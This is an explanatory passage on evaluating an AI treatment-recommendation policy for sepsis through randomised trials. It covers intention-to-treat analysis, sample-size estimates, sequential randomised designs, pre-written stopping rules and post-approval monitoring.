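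A trial should compare the groups as randomised, whether or not doctors followed the advice. Comparing patients whose doctors followed it with patients whose doctors didn't would bring confounding by indication back into the results, because doctors are likely to override the system when they see something unusual.

#### How large a trial

If the large effects in the retrospective studies were real, a trial wouldn't have to be enormous. MedDreamer estimates mortality at about 14% under its policy and 23% under clinicians. A trial with about 290 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If clinicians overrode enough recommendations to halve the effect, the trial would need about 1,270 patients per group. Detecting an improvement of two percentage points, which would still save many lives, would require about 6,700 per group.

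Randomising treatment at each decision would also help with future policies. In a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign each patient to one of the acceptable treatments at several points in their care. The hospital then knows the probability of each treatment, so it can calculate importance weights without estimating those probabilities, and doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can't bias the comparison.

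Hargrave and colleagues found that randomised data also train better policies. On one of their diseases, CQL's return was 79.4 with randomised data and 54.3 with records of standard care, while DQN's was 77.0 and −59.6 respectively. The obstacle is the number of patients required, since the first method to beat standard care did so with 2,048 patients and the largest real trial of this type that they cite had 2,876. The diseases they tested were also artificial and simplified, with 16 treatments, whereas the usual sepsis formulation has 25 dose pairs.

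#### Stopping

The team should write stopping rules before the first patient is treated, when nobody is invested in the result. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a serious fall in blood pressure under usual care, and the team agrees to pause the trial if six or more of the first twenty patients have one. If the policy left the 10% rate unchanged, the trial would be paused about 1% of the time. But if the policy tripled the rate to 30%, the trial would continue 42% of the time. An early stage with few patients can catch only severe harm, so the trial's independent monitors need to review single events as well as totals.

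Approval shouldn't be permanent, because patients, staff and treatment standards change and doctors adapt to the system. Zhao recommends tracking the mix of treatments, outcomes in different groups, overrides and data quality, and responding to a material change with a review, a return to the previous system or a new prospective test. Replacing the simulator or changing the reward should count as a material change, because either can produce a different policy. EHR-MPC lets a doctor change the goal at the bedside, so the hospital would have to decide which goals its tests had covered and block the others.
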